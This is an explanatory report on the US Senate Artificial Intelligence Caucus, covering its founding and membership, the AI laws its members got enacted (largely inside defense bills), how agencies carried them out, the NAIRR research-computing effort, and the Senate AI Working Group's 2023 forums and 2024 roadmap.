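# The Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus: its influence on US AI policy and its limits

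## What the Senate AI Caucus is and how it relates to the House caucus

The Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus is a voluntary, bipartisan group of US senators interested in AI. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, founded it in March 2019. Heinrich still co-chairs it, now with Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. The House of Representatives has a separate and slightly older group, the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, or House AI Caucus. Neither group can pass a bill or send one to the floor for a vote. Their members can do so only through their committee seats and their own votes, so it is hard to tell what the Senate caucus has achieved as a body.

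### What a caucus can and cannot do

The AI caucuses are among the many groups that lawmakers form around a shared interest, such as steel, diabetes or shipbuilding. In Congress, "caucus" can also mean all the senators or representatives of one party. The fullest official guide to the shared-interest groups, the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023), counted 820 of them in 2021–22, including 75 in the Senate. Fifty years earlier there were five, all in the House.

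A senator can start a caucus without anyone's permission. The Senate keeps no register of caucuses, has never written separate rules for them and gives them no money, so senators run them with their own office staff and budgets. House caucuses are a little more formal. They can register with the Committee on House Administration, and representatives may then have their personal staff help with the caucus's work. A registered caucus gets no office space or right to free mail, and it may not accept outside donations. In 2021–22, 11 large House groups could also pool money for staff.

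The Senate refers bills on a subject to the committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee responsible for that subject, such as Armed Services for defense. The committee can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses, rewrite a bill and vote to send it to the full Senate, and it has a public budget and professional staff. A caucus can invite the head of an AI company to a briefing, but the executive can decline. Its members can agree on the text of a bill, but one of them must then introduce it as an individual senator, and a committee normally has to take it up. The only caucus with formal power is the Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control, which was established by a 1985 law and has the status of a standing committee. Congress has passed no such law for the AI Caucus.

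The Congressional Research Service observed that lawmakers can set up an informal caucus as soon as an issue appears and use it to settle differences between committees, parties or chambers where jurisdiction is unclear. AI is a good candidate for a caucus because several Senate committees share responsibility for it. Armed Services handles the Pentagon's use of AI, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs handles its use in civilian agencies, and Commerce covers much of the research and consumer policy.

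Informal groups have sometimes become powerful, at least when they had staff. Liberal and moderate House Democrats formed the Democratic Study Group in 1959, and its paid researchers wrote briefings on upcoming votes. In a 1977 survey, 37 percent of House members and 66 percent of legislative assistants said they relied heavily on its material. The House ended its system of publicly supported member groups in 1995. A Senate caucus has no money of its own and depends on the time its members' aides can spare.

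Critics of caucuses say that there are now so many that each has little influence, and that they give special interests undue attention. They also see a conflict of interest when a lawmaker promotes a subject in a caucus and then judges bills on it in a committee. Heinrich was in that position when he founded the AI Caucus, since he sat on the Armed Services Committee. The overlap was also an advantage, because his committee seat gave him a formal role in writing the defense bills that later included much of the caucus's legislation.

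One caucus member, Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper, wants a body with more authority than the caucus. In a November 19, 2026 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader, he wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI and should consider a select committee (one created for a particular subject) with "power and resources" to keep pace (Senator John Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The letter does not mention the AI Caucus.

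### How a small bill becomes law inside a large one

A bill normally becomes law after a committee approves it, both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Small bills often stall because Senate floor time is scarce, a single senator can block a quick vote, and ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 votes. Portman saw this happen with the Deepfake Task Force Act, a proposal for standards to help people trace where digital content comes from. The Homeland Security committee approved it twice with bipartisan support, according to Portman's (2023) *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, but the bill had still not become law.

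Senators therefore try to add their own text to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. The most dependable one is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and has passed every year since the early 1960s. A senator can persuade the Armed Services Committee to include a smaller bill in its draft, or file the text as an amendment when the NDAA reaches the floor. Negotiators from the two chambers then settle on one version, and may trim or drop the addition. Each chamber takes a single final vote on the whole package. A year-end spending act, or omnibus, can carry small bills in much the same way, and the threat of a government shutdown pressures Congress to pass it.

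In 2019 Heinrich filed the text of the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a bill for a national AI strategy, as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal year 2020. Portman and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, cosponsored the amendment, which called for $2.2 billion over five years, according to his office's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. It did not become law that year, but a version went into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. President Trump vetoed that act over unrelated matters, including legal protections for social media companies. Congress overrode the veto, and the AI provisions became law as part of a document of more than 5,000 pages.

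Congress had also used an NDAA, the one for fiscal 2019, to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), as Senator Martin Heinrich's office noted in *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*. Many of the bills that caucus members introduced came from the commission's recommendations.

Portman saw the passage of so much AI legislation through big bills as a sign of how closely AI policy and national security are connected. In Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (January 2021), a Senate aide called the reliance on big bills partly a "symptom of gridlock," but also thought that many of the AI bills belonged in a defense act. Gridlock better explains some of them, such as the fiscal 2021 NDAA's plan for giving civilian researchers access to computing power and the rules for AI in ordinary government agencies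 in that winter's omnibus.

The method also makes the caucus harder to judge. A senator who voted for the NDAA may have supported its AI provisions, disliked them or never read them, so the final vote is poor evidence of how far the caucus had persuaded its colleagues. Records of who wrote the provisions and who got them into the bill would be better evidence.

### Founding and membership

The caucus began a month after a White House initiative on AI. On February 11, 2019, Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative, which called on federal agencies to prioritize AI research and development. Heinrich welcomed the new investment the same day in *Heinrich Statement On The American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019). On March 12, he announced the caucus in an Armed Services subcommittee, as his office recorded in *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence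 Caucus In The U.S. Senate* (2019).

Schatz, Gary Peters of Michigan, Joni Ernst of Iowa and Cory Gardner of Colorado joined the two founders at the launch, giving the caucus three Democrats and three Republicans. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that a main goal was to connect members of Congress and their staff with experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. The founders meant the caucus to complement the White House initiative, and they promised policy that would keep the US economy competitive "while maintaining important ethical standards." Portman later said that the Senate had needed "in-house expertise and leadership" on AI, and that without it other countries might get ahead. These aims leave room for regulation but do not include binding rules for AI developers.

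By January 2021 the caucus had eight members and was planning a membership drive, Nextgov reported. Gardner had lost his seat by then. Portman retired from the Senate in January 2023, and Rounds had replaced him as co-chair by that September, when Senator Martin Heinrich's *Artificial Intelligence* page advertised a joint appearance by the two co-chairs. Heinrich and Rounds also sat on the AI Working Group of 2023–24, a separate group of four senators that included Schumer.

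The Senate AI Caucus's page, *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, listed 17 senators in July 2026. The table sorts them by whether they will still be in the Senate when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

| Status | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | Booker (New Jersey), Coons (Delaware), Hassan (New Hampshire), Heinrich (New Mexico), Hickenlooper (Colorado), Kelly (Arizona), Luján (New Mexico), Rosen (Nevada), Schatz (Hawaii) | Rounds (South Dakota), Young (Indiana) |
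| Leaving by January 3, 2027 | Peters (Michigan) | Ernst (Iowa), Husted (Ohio), Lummis (Wyoming) |
| Left in January 2025 | None | Braun (Indiana), Romney (Utah) |

This list still included Mike Braun and Mitt Romney a year and a half after they left the Senate. Someone had edited it since their departure, because it also included Jon Husted, who became a senator in January 2025. The list is therefore an unreliable guide to who was taking part. It named 15 sitting senators.

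Ernst, Lummis and Peters did not seek re-election in 2026. Husted, who held Portman's old seat, lost a special election to the Democrat Sherrod Brown (Stevenson, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*, 2026). Husted's term ends on December 15, but Brown expected to wait until January 3 to take the seat if the Senate had already finished its work for the year (Brown, *Answering your questions*, 2026). Rounds won a third term (Associated Press, *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota*, 2026), so both co-chairs remain. Without new recruits, the caucus will have two Republicans and nine Democrats, including Heinrich and Schatz, the last of the original six members.

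### The House AI Caucus

The House had an AI caucus before the Senate did. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, launched it in 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair. Delaney's office gave an earlier founding date of 2015 in its announcement, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. The first list of members included five more Democrats, and IBM hosted a congressional briefing in June 2017 as one of the caucus's early events. The caucus's mission was to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI, and to ensure that Americans benefited from rapid innovation.

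The next Democratic co-chair, Jerry McNerney of California, said in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs* that the meetings drew about 15 members of Congress on average and that staff often packed the room, even on days when many people were leaving Washington. He thought this was unusual for a caucus, though as a co-chair he was not a neutral observer. McNerney later led the group with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican. They started AI Across America with the nonprofit SeedAI, which the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus described as a series of expert forums on bringing AI education, training and research to more communities. By July 2026 the caucus had four chairs: the Democrats Don Beyer and Doris Matsui and the Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte. Beyer also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started in the House with 26 members,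 as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

The clearest link between the House and Senate groups is the companion bill, a matching bill introduced in the other chamber. McNerney sponsored a House version of the AI in Government Act, which aimed to bring AI expertise into federal agencies. The Senate sponsors in 2019 were Portman, Schatz, Gardner and Kamala Harris, according to the Data Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bill. All but Harris were founding members of the Senate caucus. The act became law in the December 2020 omnibus. Members of the two groups worked together again on the CREATE AI Act of 2023, a bill to give researchers computing power and data.

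The caucuses also drew on similar experts. Both promised to bring in people from universities, government and industry, and the NSCAI advised Congress as a whole. This overlap does not show that the caucuses planned their briefings together. They have no known standing joint body or regular joint program. Their cooperation seems to have taken place between individual offices, one bill at a time.

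The Senate aide who spoke to Nextgov said the Senate caucus had worked "hand-in-hand" with colleagues on the House Science Committee for many months to move the AI Initiative Act. The committee has jurisdiction over bills on federal research, so its agreement carried formal weight that the House AI Caucus's could not. Some representatives have belonged to both the committee and the House caucus, but the aide's account is evidence only of a tie to the committee. The aide also said that the House caucus had existed for a few years and that the Senate group was now "driving the conversation in Congress on AI."

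Supporters of the Senate AI Caucus can argue that it shaped federal law, because its members wrote AI bills and got them enacted, often inside the NDAA. Others would say it mainly educated the Senate, giving members and staff a place to learn about AI before most of their colleagues paid attention to it. Skeptics can reply that it had little influence on AI safety law, since by early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute placing binding, federally enforced safety duties on the developers of the most capable models.

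## The case that the caucus shaped federal law

Portman and Heinrich judge the caucus by the bills its members got enacted. In January 2021, Portman told Nextgov that "all eight bills that became law in 2020" now had to be carried out. The Senate AI Caucus counts 15 enacted bills since 2019. In December 2023, Portman described the result as a "tradition of consistent bipartisan legislating." Heinrich's office has called the AI provisions in the fiscal 2021 NDAA the most significant advances for AI ever.

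The argument for the caucus is that the Senate had done little on AI before 2019, and that within two years a group of about eight senators had helped create a national research program, rules for the government's own AI and training for the armed forces. Portman said this was possible because neither party had a fixed position on AI.

### Which laws are on the list

The caucus's page lists five of the 15 bills, and Portman's 2023 statement adds three. A ninth bill, by Portman and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat in the caucus, became law in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Bipartisan AI Advancement Legislation Enacted Together With FY 2022 NDAA*. In the table, "P.L." stands for "public law" and precedes each statute's number.

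| Bill | Where it became law | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act | P.L. 116-92, sections 230 and 231 (fiscal 2020 NDAA) | The Pentagon plans for a digital engineering workforce |
| AI Initiative Act | P.L. 116-283, sections 5101–5105 (fiscal 2021 NDAA) | The president runs a national AI research initiative, coordinated by a White House office |
| NAIRR Task Force Act | P.L. 116-283, section 5106 | Experts from government, industry and universities plan a shared research computing system |
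| Deepfake Report Act | P.L. 116-283, section 9004 | The Department of Homeland Security reports each year on the threat from deepfakes |
| AI for the Armed Forces Act | P.L. 116-283, sections 594 and 1751 | The Pentagon follows NSCAI recommendations on AI training |
| AI in Government Act | P.L. 116-260, Division U, Title I (December 2020 omnibus) | The White House budget office guides agencies' use of AI, and the federal personnel office plans for AI staff |
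| AI for the Military Act | P.L. 117-81, section 228 (fiscal 2022 NDAA) | The Pentagon educates its leaders about AI and other new technologies |
| Advancing American AI Innovation Act | P.L. 117-81 | The Pentagon tests data libraries that companies can use to build military AI |
| AI Training Act | P.L. 117-207 (October 2022) | The White House budget office trains the federal staff who buy and manage AI |

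These nine bills were enacted through five statutes, and only the AI Training Act became law on its own. Five of the nine are among Portman's eight from 2020, although four of those five were in the defense act, which did not become law until January 1, 2021. If the caucus's 15 include Portman's eight, three bills from 2020 and three from other years remain unidentified.

The Advancing American AI Act, part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA, may be a tenth example. It requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and protects government data in AI contracts. Peters and Portman had been promoting a separate bill to protect data that contractors handle with AI.

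The best independent support for the caucus's claim comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), the GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements, which came from five statutes, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Three of the five statutes are in the table, and a fourth is the Advancing American AI Act. Caucus members were therefore involved in most of the statutes that set AI requirements across the federal government.

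### How the AI Initiative Act became law

Senator Martin Heinrich introduced S. 1558 in May 2019, a $2.2 billion bill intended to build an AI workforce and speed up the use of AI in government, universities and industry. When he filed it as an amendment to the fiscal 2020 National Defense Authorization Act, his office stressed China's use of AI for mass surveillance and the risk of letting other countries set ethical standards.

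That year's final defense act included the founders' narrow Pentagon measure, the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act, but not their large civilian bill. The House Science Committee had its own bill, the National AI Initiative Act, and worked with the Senate sponsors on the version that passed the next year.

The House bill gave the law its name. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), a bill that would amend the law, cites it as the "National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020." Heinrich's office says that the NDAA contained a "modified version" of his bill, and describes the National AI Initiative Act as a separate part of the package that set up research institutes at universities. The caucus claims only sections 5101–5105, although the enacted initiative runs through several more titles. Most likely, the Senate sponsors supplied an early bill and much of the sustained effort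 to pass it, while the House committee supplied the framework and much of the text. A line-by-line comparison of the two bills with the statute would show how much of Heinrich's wording survived.

Section 5101 directs the president to provide steady support for AI research through grants, test facilities and access to data and computing. It also covers education, coordination between agencies and cooperation with allies. The section expires in January 2031. Section 5102 places a National AI Initiative Office in the White House science office. The first Trump administration announced that office in its final days. An advisory committee of outside experts followed in April 2022.

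The $2.2 billion should be treated more cautiously, because an authorization act such as the NDAA permits spending, but Congress must provide the money in separate appropriations acts. Nextgov described the enacted version as funding billions of dollars of investment over five years. Those billions were a plan for later budgets, so the caucus cannot count them as money it secured.

### How much credit belongs to the caucus

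Many of the ideas came from the NSCAI. Portman credited it with the original concept of the NAIRR, and the AI for the Armed Forces Act put its training recommendations into law. The AI for the Military Act also drew on its work, as did the data library pilot, according to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *Rosen, Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. The commission had also raised the need to train federal buyers of AI, which brings the total to five of the nine bills in the table. The AI Initiative Act is a better example of the founders' own initiative, because Heinrich introduced it before the commission had made its main recommendations.

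The commission could only recommend, however, so someone in Congress had to draft each bill, find cosponsors and get it into a larger act. This did not always work. In 2021 Heinrich and Portman proposed the AI Capabilities and Transparency Act, also based on the commission's final report. The bill included a $50 million Pentagon fund for AI prototypes and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a way to accredit organizations that would review military, intelligence and FBI systems for effects on privacy and civil rights. Neither the caucus nor Portman lists the bill among the laws they passed. In 2023 Portman was still urging Congress to enact the commission's remaining recommendations.

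Peters and Portman both belonged to the caucus, but their committee seats gave them the formal power to advance the AI Training Act. When they wrote the bill, Peters chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and Portman was its senior Republican. The committee's *Peters and Portman Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce’s Understanding* records that the bill passed the Senate in December 2021 and the House the next year.

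Portman sponsored or helped lead all nine bills, and Heinrich had a leading part in at least five. None of the nine became law after October 2022, and Portman retired three months later. This pattern suggests that the two senators and their aides did much of the work behind the caucus's legislative record, with Portman contributing the most. The evidence is somewhat skewed because Portman's statement is one of the main sources for the list. The six unidentified bills might also not fit the pattern.

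Heinrich has continued to influence defense law. The fiscal 2025 NDAA requires reports to Congress whenever the Pentagon approves a lethal autonomous weapon, a provision that mirrors one of his amendments. His office credits him with the provision.

Defenders of the caucus can argue that, with no staff or budget, it could only work through individual members. The Senate aide who spoke to Nextgov said that "we put hundreds of hours on these AI bills" in 2020, and described the caucus itself as working with the House. The founders also met, or at least kept working with, most of their main cosponsors through the caucus. It plausibly helped, but several of these senators already shared committees and might have worked together anyway. There is strong evidence that caucus members shaped these laws, but much weaker evidence that the caucus itself made the difference.

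### What the laws regulate

Portman acknowledged the limits of the legislation. He said in 2023 that the laws passed in the previous two Congresses had promoted research and created rules for "the government's (rather than the private sector's) use of AI." He thought this was natural for a new technology, and that debate was only then turning to whether AI needed regulation beyond existing law.

He was wary of that next step. He opposed a single regulator, which he called a "Food and Drug Administration for algorithms," because AI has many uses. He thought anyone proposing new regulatory powers should first show where existing ones fell short. But he accepted that some gaps might need new law, including ways to monitor and manage new risks from the most advanced systems. None of the nine laws does this, and a company could train and release a powerful model without having to meet any safety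 requirement in them.

Rules for the government can still have real force. The caucus describes the AI in Government Act on its page as the first to set rules for the government's own use of AI. The act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to advise agencies on buying and using AI and on preventing illegal discrimination. OMB later ordered agencies to stop using AI that did not comply with its risk-management practices. When a commenter questioned its authority to do so, OMB (2024) cited the act as legal support.

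The act has also outlasted a change of president. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and OMB replaced its 2024 guidance that April. The new administration could change what the guidance said, but the law still requires OMB to update it every two years until 2037, with the next version due by April 3, 2027. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that the administration also kept chief AI officers, procurement reforms and inventories of AI uses.

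### What agencies did with the laws

In 2021 Portman said that making sure agencies carried out the new laws swiftly and effectively would be a priority. The AI in Government Act is a good test of how well they did so, because it set deadlines and three Stanford researchers checked whether agencies met them.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined that act and two of Trump's executive orders on AI. They broke the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public records for each one in October and November 2022. They gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous. They could verify fewer than 40 percent as implemented, and for 26 of the 45 they could not confirm whether the government had acted. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, although the three texts were partly meant to make the government's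 AI work public.

The result for the AI in Government Act was mixed. Agencies had met none of its four requirements with deadlines:

- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, owed Congress a plan for an official category of AI jobs by May 2021.
- OMB owed agencies its guidance by October 2021, and agencies were to publish their own plans six months later.
- OPM had to create the job category by July 2022.
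- OPM had to estimate each agency's need for AI staff by the same date.

The researchers did find some success with requirements that had no deadline. The General Services Administration, which provides buildings and technology to other agencies, had an AI Center of Excellence, for example. But the GAO dates that center to the fall of 2019, more than a year before the act passed, so the law probably gave the existing center a permanent basis.

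The study's most striking findings were that 88 percent of the agencies it examined had not published plans on regulating AI, and that about half or more had not published an inventory of their AI uses. The executive orders, not caucus laws, required both the plans and the inventories. The study also left out the National AI Initiative Act and the AI Training Act, so it cannot be used to judge all the caucus's legislation.

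Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions about which agencies had to comply. They urged Congress to provide more resources. The lawmakers who wrote the laws therefore bear some of the responsibility, because they gave agencies new duties without making sure they had the people to perform them.

OPM and OMB both missed their deadlines. MeriTalk reported that OPM identified the skills needed for AI jobs in July 2023, about a year late. At a House hearing about three years after the act passed, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, complained that OPM had produced neither the job category nor the estimate of talent gaps. Ho made a similar point in Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). He praised OPM's recent efforts to speed up hiring but warned that without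 the job category and the estimate, the White House's AI "talent surge" could become a "talent blip." OMB issued its guidance in March 2024, nearly two and a half years late.

The GAO's audits show a similar delay. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting AI requirements in laws and executive orders. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them. Reporting has improved more. Agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses in the inventories that the GAO reviewed in 2023, and Digital Government Hub (2026) reports more than 3,600 across 41 agencies in 2025. Congress had required the inventories in the Advancing American AI Act. The increase also reflects the spread of AI, and the length of the list is weak evidence of how well agencies use their systems.

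The Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act had called for a chief officer at the Pentagon to recruit and manage digital engineers. Five years later, Congress added a provision to the fiscal 2025 NDAA pressing the department to carry out that requirement, with a focus on AI staff.

### The unfinished case of the NAIRR

The NAIRR is the clearest example of a caucus law leading to something researchers can use. Training and testing AI takes computing power that many universities cannot afford. The Task Force Act, which Portman and Heinrich led, required a group of experts to work out how the country could build, govern and sustain a shared system, but it did not buy any computing power. Portman hoped this would help researchers far from the main technology centers.

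The task force delivered its plan in 2023. That October, Biden directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) by executive order to launch a pilot, which opened in January 2024. The pilot continued after Trump revoked the order. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with AI resources. According to the NSF, more than 25 private partners took part.

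Caucus members have had less success making the NAIRR permanent by law. Heinrich, Rounds, Todd Young and Cory Booker introduced the first CREATE AI Act in July 2023. The AI Working Group later endorsed it in its roadmap, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it in the summer of 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a House version in 2025. It would rely on contributions from federal agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*.

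The four senators tried again on April 29, 2026, with S. 4441. The bill would give the NSF a year to establish the NAIRR, with a management office and a free tier of access for researchers, educators and students. It authorizes no specific sum. Husted and Schumer have since cosponsored it, but in June BillTrack50 still listed no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

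The NSF has moved ahead without the bill. It invited proposals for a NAIRR operations center in September 2025, and a year later awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for coordination, a national web portal, training and user support. Most of the computing must come from federal, academic and private partners. Heinrich had also put $30 million for the NAIRR into a fiscal 2025 appropriations bill, according to his office's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, but the money could not be spent unless the bill became law.

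The caucus's founders can fairly claim to have started this process. Their 2021 law produced the plan, and administrations of both parties then acted on it. But the NAIRR still depends on the NSF's priorities and annual budgets. Without the CREATE AI Act, a future administration could let it lapse when the five-year award ends.

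## The case that the caucus educated the Senate and widened its concerns

Much of what a caucus does would never appear in a law. The senators who set up the AI Caucus planned to learn about the technology, according to Nextgov, and the caucus says it "regularly engages members and staff in conversation" about AI. On this view, the early start prepared the two co-chairs to help teach their colleagues when the whole Senate became interested in 2023.

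Their interests had also begun to spread beyond defense and competition with China. The Senate aide who spoke to Nextgov in January 2021 said the sponsors of the Deepfake Report Act wanted the government to study threats to Americans' civil rights, not just foreign propaganda. Portman wanted Congress to turn next to the future of work. Neither mentioned the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

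### Briefings in the caucus's own name

There is little public evidence of teaching by the caucus itself. Its page lists no briefings, speakers or dates. The best-documented event is a one-hour briefing for congressional staff on March 12, 2021, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) organized with the Senate and House AI caucuses. According to the invitation, Stanford HAI's *AI in 2020*, Jack Clark, Deep Ganguli, Terah Lyons and Michael Sellitto were to present the 2021 AI Index, an annual report on progress in AI, and take questions. Only people with a congressional email address could register, and the number who attended is unknown.

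Aides from the two caucuses also spoke at a Wilson Center event on the AI agenda for the 2021–22 Congress, according to the Washington research institution's *Assessing the AI Agenda*. Their appearance suggests that outsiders thought the aides understood the subject, but it gives little evidence of what other senators learned from them.

The claim that the caucus itself educated the Senate rests mostly on the caucus's own description of its work. No one has given an attendance figure for the Senate group like McNerney's estimate of 15 members at a typical House caucus meeting, and no one has surveyed senators about whether they relied on the group. Its members may have met often in private, since a caucus does not have to publish a calendar.

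### The AI Working Group

The evidence is much better for the AI Working Group, in which Heinrich and Rounds joined Schumer and Young. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* reports that Schumer began assembling it before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress on May 16, 2023. The four senators met every couple of weeks from June, according to *READ OUT*, from Heinrich's office. All except Schumer are on the caucus's membership list. As majority leader, Schumer could get the whole Senate's attention in a way that a caucus could not.

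In a letter to colleagues that June, the group announced three briefings for senators (Axios, 2023). They would cover the state of AI, how the United States could keep its lead, and how the American military and its adversaries were using the technology. The military briefing was classified, and the group later called it the first such briefing for all senators that dealt only with AI.

The last of the three briefings took place on July 26. Schumer told the Senate that the speakers would be Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, Sethuraman Panchanathan of the National Science Foundation and Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. José-Marie Griffiths, who had served on the NSCAI, moderated. Senator Richard Blumenthal said afterward that the panel had discussed AI's benefits and the need to invest in it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear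 from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023).

The nine AI Insight Forums followed between September and December. The senators moderated them and invited all their colleagues and relevant staff. More than 150 experts took part. The table shows how many people the appendix to the group's roadmap lists for each forum. "Business" covers companies, investors, trade groups, consultancies and law firms.

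| Date in 2023 | Subject | People listed | From business |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening forum | 31 | 19 |
| October 24 | Innovation | 21 | 8 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 | 4 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 | 9 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | 5 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 |
| November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 |
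| December 6 | AI risks | 17 | 7 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 | 10 |
| Total | | 174 | 76 |

Five people appear twice, so the lists contain 169 names. One of the five is Portman, who returned for the national security forum as co-founder of the AI Caucus.

Miller (2023) reported in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* that more than 65 senators came to the opening forum, although they could not ask questions. Far fewer seem to have come to the others. For the two forums on November 8, Miller named 11 senators besides the hosts. The forum on AI risks had two, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, neither of whom is on the caucus's list. Hickenlooper was the most frequent visitor from the caucus, attending on at least three of the later dates. These lists leave out aides, who filled much of the room for the risk forum and may have learned more than the senators.

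The discussion at that forum went well beyond competitiveness. Schumer opened by asking each of the 17 experts to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" in up to 30 seconds. These were the probabilities they assigned to disastrous and good outcomes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a figure in the double digits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He also told Miller that the people who put the risk at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

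### What the roadmap asked for

In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The senators' largest request was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI as soon as possible, the level the NSCAI had proposed. They suggested emergency spending to reach that level, with priorities including the CREATE AI Act, unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, and AI testing at NIST. They also supported more defense spending on AI but did not name a sum.

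The group left nearly all legislation to the committees of jurisdiction. It endorsed a few bills by name and supported a strong federal privacy law. Otherwise, it mostly encouraged committees to "consider", "explore" or "review" subjects such as who should be liable when AI causes harm.

The section on safeguarding against AI risks is less than two pages long. In it, the senators first encourage companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fail to meet industry standards. Compliance would be voluntary, and the industry would presumably write the standards. The senators then encourage committees to consider a "risk regime", or system of oversight, based on what AI models can do. Experts had also suggested basing one on computing power, the size of the model or the way people use it. The senators wanted a regime that could change as research advanced, while protecting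 trade secrets and allowing innovation.

They also asked committees to:

- support standard methods for testing AI, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, commercial audits and rewards for people who find flaws;
- study the difference between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed;
- work out when the law should require an evaluation before a model is deployed;
- explore a center where AI companies and the government could share information about risks;
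- consider short-, medium- and long-term risks, using indirect measures when tests cannot show what a model can do;
- write legislation to support research into reducing the risks.

The third item comes closest to a binding safety rule. The senators accepted that some circumstances might justify mandatory evaluations and asked committees to define those circumstances, but they did not recommend mandating evaluations themselves. They set no capability threshold or penalty and named no regulator. They asked directly for legislation only in the item about research.

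The national security section goes further in some ways, asking committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and develop policy from the results. It also asks them to decide when a powerful AI system should be subject to export controls or even classified. These were unusual questions for Senate leaders to ask their colleagues in 2024, and they support the view that the forums had broadened the discussion.

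### Closed doors and industry influence

The day before the first forum, Heinrich said that a divided Congress could legislate effectively on AI only through "a bipartisan team effort," according to MeriTalk. He and Rounds presented the forum as a way for members of Congress to learn from people who work with AI. Both spoke as heads of the AI Caucus, although the forum was an AI Working Group event. The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely* reported that Heinrich expected a legislative package in 2024.

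Thirteen organizations, including the AI Now Institute and Color Of Change, replied to the roadmap with a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They argued that Schumer could have held public hearings and brought existing bills to a vote. Instead, he spent a year on private meetings where senators listened to executives such as Altman and Elon Musk, while the labor and civil society groups that attended had little influence. In their view, the resulting plan would give public money to AI research without setting enforceable rules for the companies that would benefit. They noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in a year, and took the industry's praise for the roadmap as further evidence.

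Other critics agreed about the delay. AI Now's directors called the forums "a stalling tactic," and Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer who had spoken at one, compared the roadmap to a treadmill (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, worried that committees would take too long to write rules.

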